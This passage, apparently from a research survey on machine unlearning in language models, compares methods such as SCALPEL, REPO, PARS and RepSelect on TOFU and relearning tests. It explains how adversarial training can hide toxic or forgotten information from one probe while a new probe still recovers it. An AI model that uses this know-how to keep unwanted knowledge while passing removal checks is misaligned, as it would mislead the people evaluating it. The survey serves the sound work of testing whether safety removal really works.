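The TOFU result is more impressive. After forgetting 10% of the authors, Llama-2-7B-chat scored 0.99 on the test that compares its answers with those of the never-taught model. The best earlier score the researchers cite is 0.45. General performance matched the original model's. The researchers ran each model only once and did not test relearning, so the result is evidence that the model behaves like the never-taught one, but not that the knowledge was removed.

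### A filter trained to be selective

SCALPEL tries to find features that are more specific to the target. Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026), in *Neuralyzing the Trace*, argue that ordinary sparse autoencoders are poorly suited to this because they learn to rebuild hidden states. If concept $j$ contributes an average squared length $E_j$ to the hidden states, and the autoencoder captures a share $C_j$ of it, then under simplifying assumptions its loss is

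$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rebuild}} = \sum_j E_j\,(1-C_j)$$

Suppose general background has $E = 329$ and one author has $E = 1$. Capturing another 1% of the background lowers the loss by 3.29, while capturing everything about the author lowers it by only 1. The factor of 329 comes from a measurement in Qwen2.5-1.5B. It is the ratio of the variance along the three strongest background directions to the variance along the three strongest directions left in forget-set text after removing the background ones. The removal accounts for part of the gap, though a random split of the same data reportedly gave a much smaller one.

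SCALPEL adds a contrastive loss, which rewards similar features for different texts about the same author and different features for that author and the background. The researchers reworded each author's facts in many formats so that the features would depend on the facts rather than the wording. Each feature's score is its average activity on the author divided by its average activity on the background. The mean score for the top five features per author was 1.9 with an ordinary autoencoder, 4.0 with a contrastive one and 24.5 with SCALPEL, which also keeps shared and author-specific features in separate blocks.

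At the fourth layer from the end, the filter subtracts the chosen features $S$ from every hidden state:

$$h' = h - \alpha\sum_{q\in S} z_q\,d_q$$

Here $z_q$ is the activity of feature $q$ and $d_q$ is its direction. When a feature is inactive, the filter subtracts nothing for it. The table shows each method's best result on TOFU during tuning. The score is the average probability of right answers about other authors minus the average for forgotten authors.

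| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autoencoder | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.313 |
| Contrastive autoencoder | 0.528 | 0.532 | 0.518 |
| SCALPEL | 0.526 | 0.533 | 0.517 |
| GradDiff | 0.509 | 0.517 | 0.527 |
| RMU | 0.531 | 0.526 | 0.524 |

The contrastive loss made a large difference. But SCALPEL did no better than the simpler contrastive autoencoder, even though SCALPEL's features were six times as selective in Qwen. So beyond some point, more selectivity may not improve the trade-off.

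Zehavi and colleagues acknowledge that SCALPEL can't be described as removing knowledge. It leaves the original model's weights unchanged, along with all hidden states before the filter. It may suit a company that runs the model on its own servers and only needs to block the output. If the company publishes the weights, users can leave out the filter. As a next step, the researchers suggest using the features to guide permanent changes to the weights.

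### When the test becomes the target

REPO's discriminator is a kind of probe, and another probe may still detect toxicity in a model trained to defeat the first. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, and the first is 1 for toxic text and −1 for acceptable text. A discriminator learns to read the first coordinate. Training could set that coordinate to zero and move the same signal to the second. The discriminator's accuracy would fall to 50%, while a new one trained on the finished model would reach 100%. During training, the discriminator can learn to read the second coordinate, but it may learn too slowly or be too simple to read a more complicated encoding.

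Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, found this failure in practice. They trained text classifiers against an adversary that tried to predict a demographic attribute of the writer. The adversary's accuracy fell to 49.0%, no better than chance, but a new classifier with the same architecture as the adversary, trained on the same data, reached 56.0%. This was lower than the accuracy reached on models trained without an adversary, so adversarial training had removed some of the information but not all.

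Later work found the same problem in other settings. *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* (2019) reports that an extra processing step made sensitive attributes much easier to infer from representations that had been adversarially trained to hide them. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) found that a new classifier could still recover attributes after the adversary's predictions had worsened. The paper's explanation is that the adversaries had too little capacity and that the attributes were correlated with what the model is supposed to predict.

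A stronger adversary may not help remove an unwanted feature that is correlated with a wanted one. If the two labels usually agree, an adversary can predict the unwanted label from the wanted feature alone. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) describes a case in which the adversary is equally accurate whether or not the unwanted feature is still present, so its accuracy gives training no reliable signal to remove that feature.

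The adversary's capacity affects how well REPO works. In GPT-2 Small, a one-layer discriminator lowered toxicity on outside prompts from 0.512 to 0.240, and a two-layer discriminator lowered it to 0.191. The larger discriminator evidently used information that the smaller one missed, and an even larger one might find more. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues don't report training a new probe on the finished model, which would be the most direct check for remaining information. The probe should also cover earlier layers, since the discriminator wasn't applied to them.

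The same objection applies to PARS, which trains against probes at several layers. A convincing test would use a different kind of probe, at layers not used in training. Reisizadeh and colleagues found with RMU that the choice of probe can determine the result even when no probe was used in training.

Losses on outputs have a similar weakness, since the model often forgets only when prompted with the wordings used in training. Yang and Yeung found that forgetting generalized better to new wordings with methods that edit the weights directly, such as task-vector subtraction, but these methods did more damage to retained knowledge.

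Different tests can also give conflicting results for the same model. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), researchers edited a model so that it no longer produced a planted secret. Fifty steps of training on other material never raised the secret's probability above 0.26%, which by itself suggests that the secret was removed. Yet a probe could still identify the secret's trace perfectly. Training on the secret restored it within one to three steps, but this is weaker evidence that the secret had remained, because the training also reteaches it.

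RepSelect's developers tuned it against a relearning test, although its loss contains no adversary. They tried 30 settings for every method, searching for the lowest answer probability after relearning, and reported the average of the ten best runs on that measure. They acknowledge that this makes all the results optimistic. RepSelect kept most of its advantage when they reported the median run instead.

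The tests not used to choose the settings are more informative. Sondej and colleagues rounded the weights to 4 or 8 bits, trained the model on biology text or Wikipedia, and ran a relearning test confined to the weak directions that RepSelect edits. The answer probability stayed between 1.9% and 2.7%. These tests all measure the output, so a new probe of the hidden states might still find some of the answers.
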